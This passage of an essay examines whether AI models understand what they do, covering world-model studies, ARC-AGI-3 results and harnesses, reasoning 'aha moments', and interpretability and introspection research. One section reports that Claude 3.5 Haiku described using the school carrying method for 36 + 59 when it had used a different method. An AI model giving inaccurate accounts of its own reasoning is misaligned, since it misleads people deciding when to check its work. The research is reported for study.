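In one case from the first task, the model recommended a change that was supposed to reduce cache misses, which delay a processor by making it fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3 per cent faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed. In the second task, the model correctly identified an earlier change as the cause of unstable training, but the network's error rose from 0.77 to 1.17 after the model's fix.

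Chacón Sartori argues that a system understands only if it acts well because its explanation is right. The training case is less surprising, since doctors often diagnose diseases they can't cure. The faster program is more troubling, because the speedup would lead most users to believe the explanation.

The evidence is thin, though. It comes from two tasks that differ in many ways besides how much the model can observe. An explanation counts as correct if the measurement it mentions changes as predicted, which can happen by coincidence. Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty in these scores at 10 to 15 points. The gain to be explained is also very small, at 1.3 per cent.

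### Larger models and human inconsistency

The taxi and orbit networks may be a poor guide to large language models. Each was trained on one kind of data, while a large model's training data includes physics textbooks and descriptions of Manhattan. Vafa himself told the Harvard Gazette that language models can produce correct instructions for stacking a marble, a beach ball, a stove pot and grass, which suggests some workable grasp of physics.

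Both of his studies include a small test of large models. In the first, GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency.

In the orbit study, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's positions and ten values of the force. The prompt said that the planet was orbiting the Sun, but not that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining values were poor. Within one solar system the masses don't change, so each value is a constant divided by *r*². This inverse-square law of gravity was certainly in the models' training data, so with the mention of the Sun they had enough information to guess that the values were forces.

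The orbit test covered only five solar systems, and the models had to write out 450 values in a single answer, so it also tested long arithmetic. A model whose harness lets it run programs could try several formulas on the ten known values and have a program calculate the others. GPT-4 and o3 are well behind the best models of late 2026, so these results mostly leave open whether the objection holds for current systems.

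Another reply is that people are inconsistent too. Chacón Sartori cites a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which showed that people often give false reasons for their own choices. This is a good answer to anyone who expects a model to report accurately on its own workings. It doesn't excuse the explanation of the faster program, because that explanation was about the program, not the model's own workings. Similarly, a mechanic may understand engines even if she is wrong about why she chose a repair, but if she is wrong about why the repair worked, she has misunderstood something about the engine.

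People's mental maps are also inconsistent. In a 1978 experiment by Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe, most people placed San Diego west of Reno, presumably because California is west of Nevada, although San Diego is further east. A world model can contain errors and contradictions and still be good enough for most purposes, so a few impossible streets don't prove that a network has no map, just as this mistake doesn't prove that people have none.

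A driver who meets a closed road can also see where she is. The taxi networks had only a list of moves, with no signal when a move took them through a building. A fairer comparison would be with someone giving directions from the back of a windowless van. After sixty turns she might well have lost her place, as the wandering network did, even if she knew Manhattan perfectly well. But she would cope with a single detour, which the networks trained on shortest routes almost never did.

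## Tests with unfamiliar problems

The taxi networks got lost in the only city they had ever trained on. François Chollet, a software engineer who designs tests for AI, thinks that even success on familiar ground tells us little about intelligence. In 2019 he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In a much simplified form, his formula is

intelligence = skill reached × difficulty of generalisation / (priors + experience)

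averaged over many tasks. Priors are what the system knows at the start, and experience is what it takes in while learning the task. The difficulty of generalisation depends on how different the test situations are from the ones it learned on. If a person reaches a certain strength at chess after five hundred games and a program reaches the same strength after fifty million, they are equally skilled, but the person is far more intelligent by this definition. LeCun's comparison of teenage drivers with AI relies on the same idea, and the reader who objected to it was complaining, in effect, that he had left the teenager's earlier life out of the denominator.

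This definition calls for tests with unfamiliar problems, because developers can train a system to do almost any particular task well if they have enough examples of it. Chollet therefore wrote a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, each with its own rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic knowledge of objects and shapes. Language models did badly on them until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering.

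Puzzles of a known type don't stay novel, however. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or explain which number stood for which colour. The model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, and both were correct. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the training data contained many ARC puzzles. It added that a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, so that the model has much less to work out during the test.

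### A game without instructions

The foundation responded in March 2026 with a set of 135 small computer games, 110 of which it keeps private. One game is called s5i5, a meaningless code, because a descriptive name might give players a clue.

In the game s5i5, the player sees a square of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The instructions tell a language model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the controls do to them, or what completes a level, so the player has to try things. Clicking one cell lengthens a coloured mechanism, clicking another shortens a different one, and a third control rotates something. After finding the controls, the player still has to guess which arrangement wins and work out the order of moves that produces it.

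The first level of each game is easy enough that random play occasionally wins it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones, and the foundation checked that a million random actions would not win any of them.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model's score for the level is

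*S* = (*h*/*a*)²

with a small bonus for beating the person. A model that takes 10 actions where the person took 10 gets 100 per cent, one that takes 20 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 would get 1 per cent. In practice the foundation stops a model at five times the human number. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the score and the fifth is worth five-fifteenths, so a player who matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent.

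A score of 25 per cent could therefore mean that a model finished every level in twice the usual number of moves, or that it played a quarter of the games perfectly and failed the rest. The foundation says people can solve 100 per cent of the games because it tested each one on ten members of the public and kept only those that at least two finished. Six or more people finished many of the games, but a typical person would not finish every game.

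### Scores from April to December 2026

The middle column of this table gives scores from ARC Prize's own minimal interface, now called the Standard harness. The last column gives scores from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features designed by the model's developer.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (as rescored in April) | 0.50% | – |
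| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | – | 100% |

The scores in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* show that newer models brought no progress at first. The record then rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes that model's lead to strong logical reasoning, and The Decoder reports that the model translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. Both of Astra's scores are in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

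OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that it scored 100 per cent with the adapter. This is not a real advance on 99.9 per cent, because the test has no room left to show one. OpenAI also claims a new record on the Vals Science Index in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Models tested on the index interpret biological data and run experiments to infer how a simulated system works. These tasks are closer to science than s5i5 is, but the claim comes from the model's developer.

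The foundation also runs a competition on games that even the companies' models haven't seen. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won it in December with 72.56 per cent, using a system that runs without an internet connection. The entrants built their systems for these games, so the scores also reflect their builders' ingenuity, which is why the foundation excludes such systems from its official leaderboard.

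### Memory between moves

Astra's two scores differ by 37 points because the two harnesses let the model remember different amounts. With the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it writes. In a game such as s5i5, it loses its earlier reasoning after every click and has to work out from those notes what it was planning. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long.

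OpenAI had already complained about this in the summer. The Decoder explains that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent because the official test harness discarded its reasoning after each action, and that OpenAI claimed the model would beat Opus 5 if it could keep that reasoning. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up makes comparisons between companies fair. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the scores came from different harnesses.

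TNW also noticed that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", but only 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The comparison is striking, but the headline goes too far. The adapter supplies memory and contains nothing about the games. The foundation's early trials included a harness that did contain help, which researchers had designed while looking at a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. Astra's high score, however, held across 55 private games, so the model must have worked out the rules itself.

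The Standard harness score is better for comparing models from different companies. The adapter score is fairer for comparing a model with people, because people in the human trials kept their memory between moves. Both scores measure a model together with the software around it, not the frozen weights alone.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient in this way even after machines could finish the games. But the count of actions covers only part of Chollet's denominator, because it leaves out computation and everything the model learned in training. Astra's better run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted.

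The more serious gap is in what we know about Astra's training. ARC Prize made the private games different from the public ones, which protects the test against memorised solutions. This protects it less well against a developer training a model on an enormous variety of invented games, and ARC Prize's post doesn't discuss whether OpenAI did so. If OpenAI did, Astra still learned each new game quickly, but the games were less unfamiliar to it than they look.

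### A world model that anyone can read

The replays are better evidence about world models than the scores are. In another trial, ARC Prize gave Astra a harness that let it write and run programs. One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then one for combat, then one for the patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

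Astra built this explicit model of how the game works from its own experience and used it to plan. Researchers had to infer the taxi network's map from its routes and internal states, but anyone can read Astra's programs and check whether they describe the game. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that such systems only reproduce the surface statistics of text. As ARC Prize says, the achievement belongs to Astra and its tools together, since the people in ARC Prize's trials had no computer to program.

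The games are a weaker test of reconstrual because their designers made the later levels difficult by combining things the player had already learned. Adding patrols to a maze, for example, extends the player's understanding of the game, and a player who understood the early levels correctly never has to abandon that understanding. Many players will have guessed wrongly at first, though, so researchers could search the notes for places where a model deleted a rule it had been relying on, and check whether it then reconsidered the plans that depended on the rule.

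ARC Prize does not consider Astra an artificial general intelligence, since the games are small and deterministic and have fixed goals. The games can't establish superintelligence either, because full marks require only the efficiency of an ordinary person who finished the game, and the bonus for doing better is capped.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can solve a puzzle without using the idea the puzzle's author had in mind. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ConceptARC, a collection of grid puzzles that people find fairly easy. Each puzzle depends on one simple concept, such as being inside something or on top of it. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had to produce the answer and state the rule. The researchers judged by hand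 whether each rule was wrong, correct and intended, or correct but unintended.

Suppose that in every demonstration only the top shape remains, and its colour also happens to have the highest number. The intended rule is "keep the top shape". The rule "keep the shape whose colour has the highest number" also fits the demonstrations, and may even give the right answer to the test grid, but it ignores position.

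When the grids were presented as text, the best models were as accurate as people but used unintended rules considerably more often. When the grids were presented as pictures, the models' accuracy fell sharply, but many of the rules they stated still expressed the intended concept, and they failed to apply them. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability with text and understated it with pictures.

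Stated rules are imperfect evidence, since a model might find an answer one way and describe it another. Beger and colleagues found that the rules almost always matched the grids the models produced, even when the grids were wrong, which makes such a mismatch less likely. An unintended rule isn't unreasonable, because the demonstrations fit both rules, and people prefer the intended one because they tend to see the grids as the puzzle's author does. But people who rely on the model see them that way too, so they will be surprised when the two rules give different answers.

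The three models are from 2025. An unintended rule is also less likely to last in ARC-AGI-3, because a player has to use it again on later levels, where a rule that worked by coincidence may fail. Astra's notes contain the rules it used, so researchers could classify them in the same way.

### SuperARC and the shortest program

Hector Zenil of King's College London objects to ARC for a different reason. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he says that ARC requires a system to behave like a person, and that behaving like a person isn't necessarily intelligent. He defines a superintelligence as a system that is flawless at abstracting the key features of data and at predicting whatever can be predicted. His group published SuperARC, a test based on this definition, in *Nature Communications*.

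The test relies on algorithmic information theory, which measures how complicated something is by the shortest computer program that produces it. Take the sequence

0 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1

One program for it prints these eighteen digits as they stand. Another counts upwards in binary and writes the numbers without gaps: 0, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101, 110, 111. For eighteen digits the second program may be no shorter than the first. For a million digits it is hardly longer than before, while the first has to contain all million. The complexity of a sequence *x* is

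*K*(*x*) = the smallest |*p*| for which *U*(*p*) = *x*

where *U* is a fixed computer, *p* is a program and |*p*| is the program's length in bits.

Compression leads to prediction because every program that reproduces the digits so far can also continue them. The theory gives each program a weight of 2^(−|*p*|), where |*p*| is its length in bits, so a program 20 bits shorter than another counts about a million times as much. The counting program continues with 1, 0, 0, 0. A solver who notices only that ones have been twice as common as zeros will keep predicting ones. Zenil regards science as this kind of compression, in which a short law replaces long tables of planetary positions.

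Zenil's group asked leading language models, including versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, to predict and generate short sequences, and to work backwards from data to a model that would produce it. Some newer versions did worse than their predecessors. Zenil thinks developers have been optimising their models to look intelligent by human standards. But he told Nautilus that he now thinks people who expect general intelligence from pattern matching and more data are "more right than I believed at the beginning". He attributes the models' recent mathematical proofs to their connection with symbolic tools.

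No computer program can meet his definition taken literally. Given any program that predicts the next digit, we can write a second program that runs the first and outputs the opposite digit each time. The resulting sequence follows a fixed rule, so it can be predicted, but the first program gets every digit wrong. The test can therefore only measure how far a system falls short of an ideal, and only approximately, because no program can find the shortest program for every sequence. Researchers have to use estimates, and for short sequences these depend heavily on the choice of *U*, because a continuation that is simple in one programming language may be complicated in another.

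A 2025 preprint also compared the language models with the group's own hybrid system, which is based on the same theory and beat them on short binary sequences. A test that scores solvers by a theory will favour a system built to apply it. The decline in newer models could have other causes, such as training that prioritises conversation and long programs over guessing at strings of digits. The results predate Opus 5 and Astra. Someone should repeat the test with a model that can write and run programs, since that is how Astra dealt with tu93 and how a mathematician might look for the rule behind a sequence.

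### Changes of approach in the middle of an answer

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in R1-Zero, a model it had trained by rewarding correct answers. Partway through a mathematics problem, the model wrote that it should wait and re-evaluate its steps, though nobody had shown it examples of this. Many readers took the report as evidence that a model could have an insight.

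d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined how often such changes of approach happen and whether they help. They trained small models from the Qwen and Llama families by a method like DeepSeek's and collected more than a million attempts at three kinds of problem: cryptic crossword clues, school and competition mathematics, and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles about to free a trapped car. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each attempt contained a change of approach. Its verdicts agreed well with those of human judges.

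Changes of approach occurred in 6.3 per cent of attempts, and most of them came with worse results.

| Model and task | Attempts with a change | Correct without a change | Correct with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
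| Llama 8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |

In the paper's main comparison, the smallest model was correct 2.6 per cent of the time with a change and 16.4 per cent without. This exaggerates the difference, because more than four-fifths of the model's changes happened in Rush Hour, which it almost never solved with or without one. In crosswords, results were better with a change, but there were too few changes to rule out chance. Cryptic clues are the most like the matchstick puzzles of the three tasks, because the solver has to abandon the natural reading of the clue.

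The mathematics results show that spontaneous changes of approach seldom rescued these models, but they don't show that the changes did harm. A solver reconsiders when things are going badly, so attempts with a change will include many that were already failing. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the gap between the smallest model's attempts with and without a change shrank from 18 points to about 8. Some of the remaining gap may have the same cause, since a model can start one attempt at a problem well and another badly.

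The paper also defines an "aha moment" more strictly. Earlier versions of the model, saved during training, must have failed at the problem and rarely changed approach while attempting it. The current version must succeed more often in attempts where it changes approach than in its attempts overall. Only 1.8 per cent of samples met this definition.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers made the models reconsider their answers. After the smallest model had answered, they repeated the question and added, "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent, with larger gains where it had been most uncertain, but hardly changed in the other two tasks. In mathematics, the model corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong ones. Some of the benefit may come from having a second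 attempt. Still, like someone stuck on a matchstick puzzle, the model evidently had knowledge it wasn't using, and it needed an outside prompt to use it.

These results are not a reliable guide to the models of late 2026. The smallest model improved by only four points in mathematics during training, so it had learned little from the process that DeepSeek credited with the aha moment. For DeepSeek-R1, the paper gives the rate of changes as about 5 per cent in one place and at most 0.25 per cent in another, which does little to support or undermine the original claim. The method also counts only changes that appear in the model's written output. A model could reinterpret a problem without writing "wait", or write the word out of habit.

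### A model that has read nothing since 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. Developers would train a model only on text written by 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. This would be a real experiment based on the same idea as Felin and Holweg's thought experiment about a model from 1633.

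General relativity is a good choice because it has consequences that anyone can check. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves round its orbit by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain. Astronomers knew this figure by the 1880s. If a model derived the figure from a new principle, without adjusting anything to match it, the result would be unlikely to be luck.

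The difficulty of the test depends a good deal on the cut-off date. By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small enough region, and mathematicians had published the calculus he would need for general relativity. A model with that cut-off would have to finish a discovery that was already under way, while one with a cut-off of 1906 would also have to come up with the idea about gravity and acceleration.

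If a model trained only on text from before 1911 failed such a test, the failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from, so the model might fail only because it never became competent at physics. Researchers led from the University of Zurich have trained a model called Ranke-4B on text written up to 1913, mainly so that historians can question it about the period. It has four billion weights, far too few for a failure at theoretical physics to be informative.

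Success could be misleading too. Old books often survive in later editions with modern introductions, which could reveal the answer to the model. The experimenter also knows the answer and could give most of it away by asking, for example, whether gravity might be a matter of geometry. If the model produced a thousand theories and a physicist picked out the right one, much of the credit would belong to the physicist. For a fair test, the model would have to choose one theory itself before anyone told it which was right.

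A test based on one famous discovery also gives only one result. Every model's training data ends at some date, so researchers can already run smaller versions of the test with results published after that date, giving the model only the question and the earlier literature. They should include cases in which the old theory turned out to be right. Uranus, like Mercury, strayed from its predicted path, and in the 1840s Urbain Le Verrier explained this by keeping Newton's theory and adding an unseen planet, which astronomers soon found and named Neptune. In 1859 he explained Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet called Vulcan that doesn't exist. A model that gave the same kind of explanation for both orbits, whether a hidden planet or a new theory of gravity, would get one of them wrong.

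## What researchers find inside the networks

A model trained only on old text might arrive at the right theory of Mercury's orbit, but we couldn't tell from its answer how it had represented the problem. Researchers can look for the representation inside the network, because anyone with the weights can record every number the network computes, but it is hard to find out what those numbers stand for.

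### Reading a network's activity and editing it

A language model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a series of layers, each of which adds to it. The vector's values at a given layer are the network's internal activity there.

A *probe* is a small program trained to predict a property from this activity. Suppose researchers want to know whether a network that predicts moves in a board game tracks what is on a particular square. They record its activity in thousands of positions, label each record with what was on the square, train the probe on most of the records and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activity values for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum.

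Even an accurate probe needs a control, because the moves played so far determine the board, and a powerful probe might itself compute the board from traces of the moves. Researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights. If the probe does much better on the trained network, training probably put the information there.

A probe still can't show that the network uses the information. A mechanic can judge an engine's speed from its noise, but the noise doesn't drive the engine. To test whether the network uses a representation, researchers need an *intervention*. They change the activity so that it represents something else, leave the rest alone, and check whether the behaviour changes to match. Beckmann and colleagues edited the taxi network's representation of its position, and the network turned correctly for the new position. Damage to almost any part of a network will change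 its output somehow, so the result is convincing only if the new behaviour is the specific one that fits the edited representation.

### A board that nobody described

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole board.

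In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, and nothing in the training described a board, discs or rules. The move the network rated most likely was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. They also trained a version on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent, so it wasn't repeating memorised games.

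Linear probes misclassified at least a fifth of the squares. A more complex probe misclassified only 1.7 per cent in the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent in an untrained network. The researchers then edited the network's activity to change the probe's output for one square, and compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of mismatches per position from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, which can't have appeared in the network's training data.

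The linear probes had failed because Li and colleagues trained them to classify each square as black, white or empty. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, so it needs to represent which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and these classified about 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. The researchers could then flip a disc in the network's representation by adding a single vector at each layer.

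They also found that late in a game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Few squares are empty by then, so a shortcut may be enough to find the moves. Editing the board still changed the network's moves in these positions, so it seems to use the board and a shortcut at the same time.

Martin Wattenberg worked on both studies, but others have since repeated the basic finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board's layout from them with up to 99 per cent accuracy. These results refute the general claim that predicting the next token can teach a network only surface statistics. But Othello is a tiny world with exact rules, so they don't show that a network will build a model of anything messier.

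### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Nobody can list in advance what a commercial language model might represent. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million *features*, components that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. They then traced how features influenced one another in producing an answer. Because the trace describes the second network, they tested it by suppressing or swapping features in Claude itself.

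Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude correctly answered "Austin". When researchers replaced its internal features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model had identified the state as a step toward naming the capital, though it also used a shortcut that didn't depend on this step.

Addition was stranger. Given 36 + 59, the model followed two routes at once:

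- One route estimated the size of the answer. It treated the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60, and arrived at a sum near 92.
- The other found the last digit. It had a stored entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9, whose sum ends in 5.

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. The estimate can be quite rough, because only one in every ten numbers ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. This was not the method it had used. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but learned to add through millions of small changes to its weights.

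The model's reply is a good justification, since anyone can use it to check that the answer is 95, but it is a false account of what the model did. It could therefore mislead someone who wanted to know when to double-check the model's sums. If the model really used the school method, it would be most likely to make a mistake when there was a 1 to carry. But a bad estimate could just as easily lead to a wrong answer for 31 + 42, which has nothing to carry.

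People are often wrong about their own mental processes too, as Nisbett and Wilson showed, but few adults are wrong about whether they carried a 1 when adding. We still can't infer from this example how often models misdescribe their reasoning, because it concerns one short question to a model released in 2024. Lindsey and colleagues also say their method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the company Goodfire repeated the tracing method on a simple mechanism that researchers already understood. That replication supports the method more than it supports this particular finding.

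### Injecting a concept and asking about it

The design of these models doesn't prevent accurate self-reports. While a model writes an explanation, it can use its internal activity from earlier in the conversation as well as the words. To test whether it ever does, an experimenter needs to know what that activity contained, which is easiest when the experimenter inserted the content.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025, Lindsey (2026) did this with several Claude models. To find a vector for the concept "dust", for example, he recorded a model's activity when someone asked it about dust, and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activity, added the vector while it was responding, and asked whether it noticed anything.

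A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it detected something before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order mattered because the model could otherwise have inferred the injection from noticing that it was writing about dust. With the best layer and strength of injection, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one.

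Lindsey tested whether an injection just makes the model more likely to say yes. He asked it unrelated questions to which the right answer was no, and the injections produced no extra yeses. He also considered whether the vector makes the model more likely to talk about dust, and claiming to detect a thought is the easiest way to do so. He therefore told the model that it could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded in 18 per cent of trials.

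In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected the model's wording but not its answer about whether it detected a thought. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injection.

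In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, he inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense, then asked about it. The model said the word was an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into its activity before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. Opus 4.1 evidently used its earlier internal state to decide whether it had meant to say the word. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, showed no sign of doing this when it explained its sum.

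Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, confirmed that large open-weight models can detect when a concept has been injected, but found that they often can't say which concept it was. The models tend to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

The ability to report injected concepts depends a good deal on training. None of the models that Lindsey tested before their later training detected injected concepts more often than it raised false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also concludes that later training largely brings the ability out, but Lindsey is a co-author, so this isn't independent confirmation. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes an open model with seven billion weights that was trained to report injected concepts and could then name some that it hadn't met in that training.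 The ability therefore doesn't require an especially powerful model. This also makes it less impressive, since a model can learn to detect injections without gaining any wider self-knowledge.

### The thoughts a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues drew on a theory of the human brain to propose what distinguishes the internal states a model can report from those it can't, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's processing happens in separate, specialised systems, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can use. The theory concerns what a person can report and reason with. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

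They began by looking for the states that a model is ready to put into words. They measured how a small change in the activity at one layer affects the activity at the last layer, from which the model reads off its next token, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*ₗ

Here *h*ₗ is the vector at layer *l*, and *h*_final is the vector at the last layer, at the same or a later point in the text. Multiplying any internal vector by *J*ₗ and converting the result into token scores gives a list of words that the vector tends to make the model produce, now or later. The averaging removes effects specific to one text. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens and call the part of the activity it picks out the J-space.

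The words in the list often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

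The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, yet it seems to control what the model can report. In one experiment, the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers split the internal representation of each item into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part for another item's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with only 5 per cent for the outside part.

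In one experiment with a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the J-space vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" and gave the model various tasks.

| Task | Usual answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
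| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

The lens showed "Spanish" during all of these tasks, but only the first three depended on it. A researcher using only a probe would have concluded that the model was using the same representation every time. The model evidently had other information about the language, which it could use to write Spanish but not to answer a question about the language.

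This may explain the false report about addition. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. The result of each step entered the J-space, so the model could presumably have reported it. The computations that produced 21 may have stayed outside the J-space. If so, the model couldn't have reported them and would have had only the schoolbook explanation to give. This is a guess, because the two studies used different models and methods, but researchers could test it by applying the lens to 36 + 59.

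The lens may also explain some of the wrong guesses. The researchers began Claude's answer for it with a claim to have detected an injected thought, although they had injected nothing. The word Claude was then most likely to name was "elephant", and they found that "elephant" was already active in the J-space while Claude was reading the question. If the same is true of "apple" in the open models, then in some of these guesses the models correctly named what was active but were wrong about where it came from.

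After researchers removed the most active J-space contents, the model could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell to near zero. Its performance on school mathematics dropped much less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it could then reread its steps instead of holding them in the J-space.

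These experiments all come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't repeat the edits on Claude because they don't have its weights. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the workspace in the brain, wrote a commentary at the company's invitation, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They say they exchanged questions with Lindsey during the work and that some of the findings came in response, which is closer to expert review than to replication. *J-Space*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work shows neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them.

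The lens is also limited to concepts that have a one-token name, and it lists them without showing how they fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could all be active in a model that had connected them wrongly. If understanding a subject means grasping how its parts depend on one another, this is a serious gap, and only the swaps help to fill it.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network could contain all the right representations and still be badly organised. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect this is the normal result of training. They call a representation *fractured* if the network has several disconnected versions of what should be one idea, such as one way of adding for calculus and another for physics. They call it *entangled* if things that should be separate affect each other, as when changing the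 hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees in the background.

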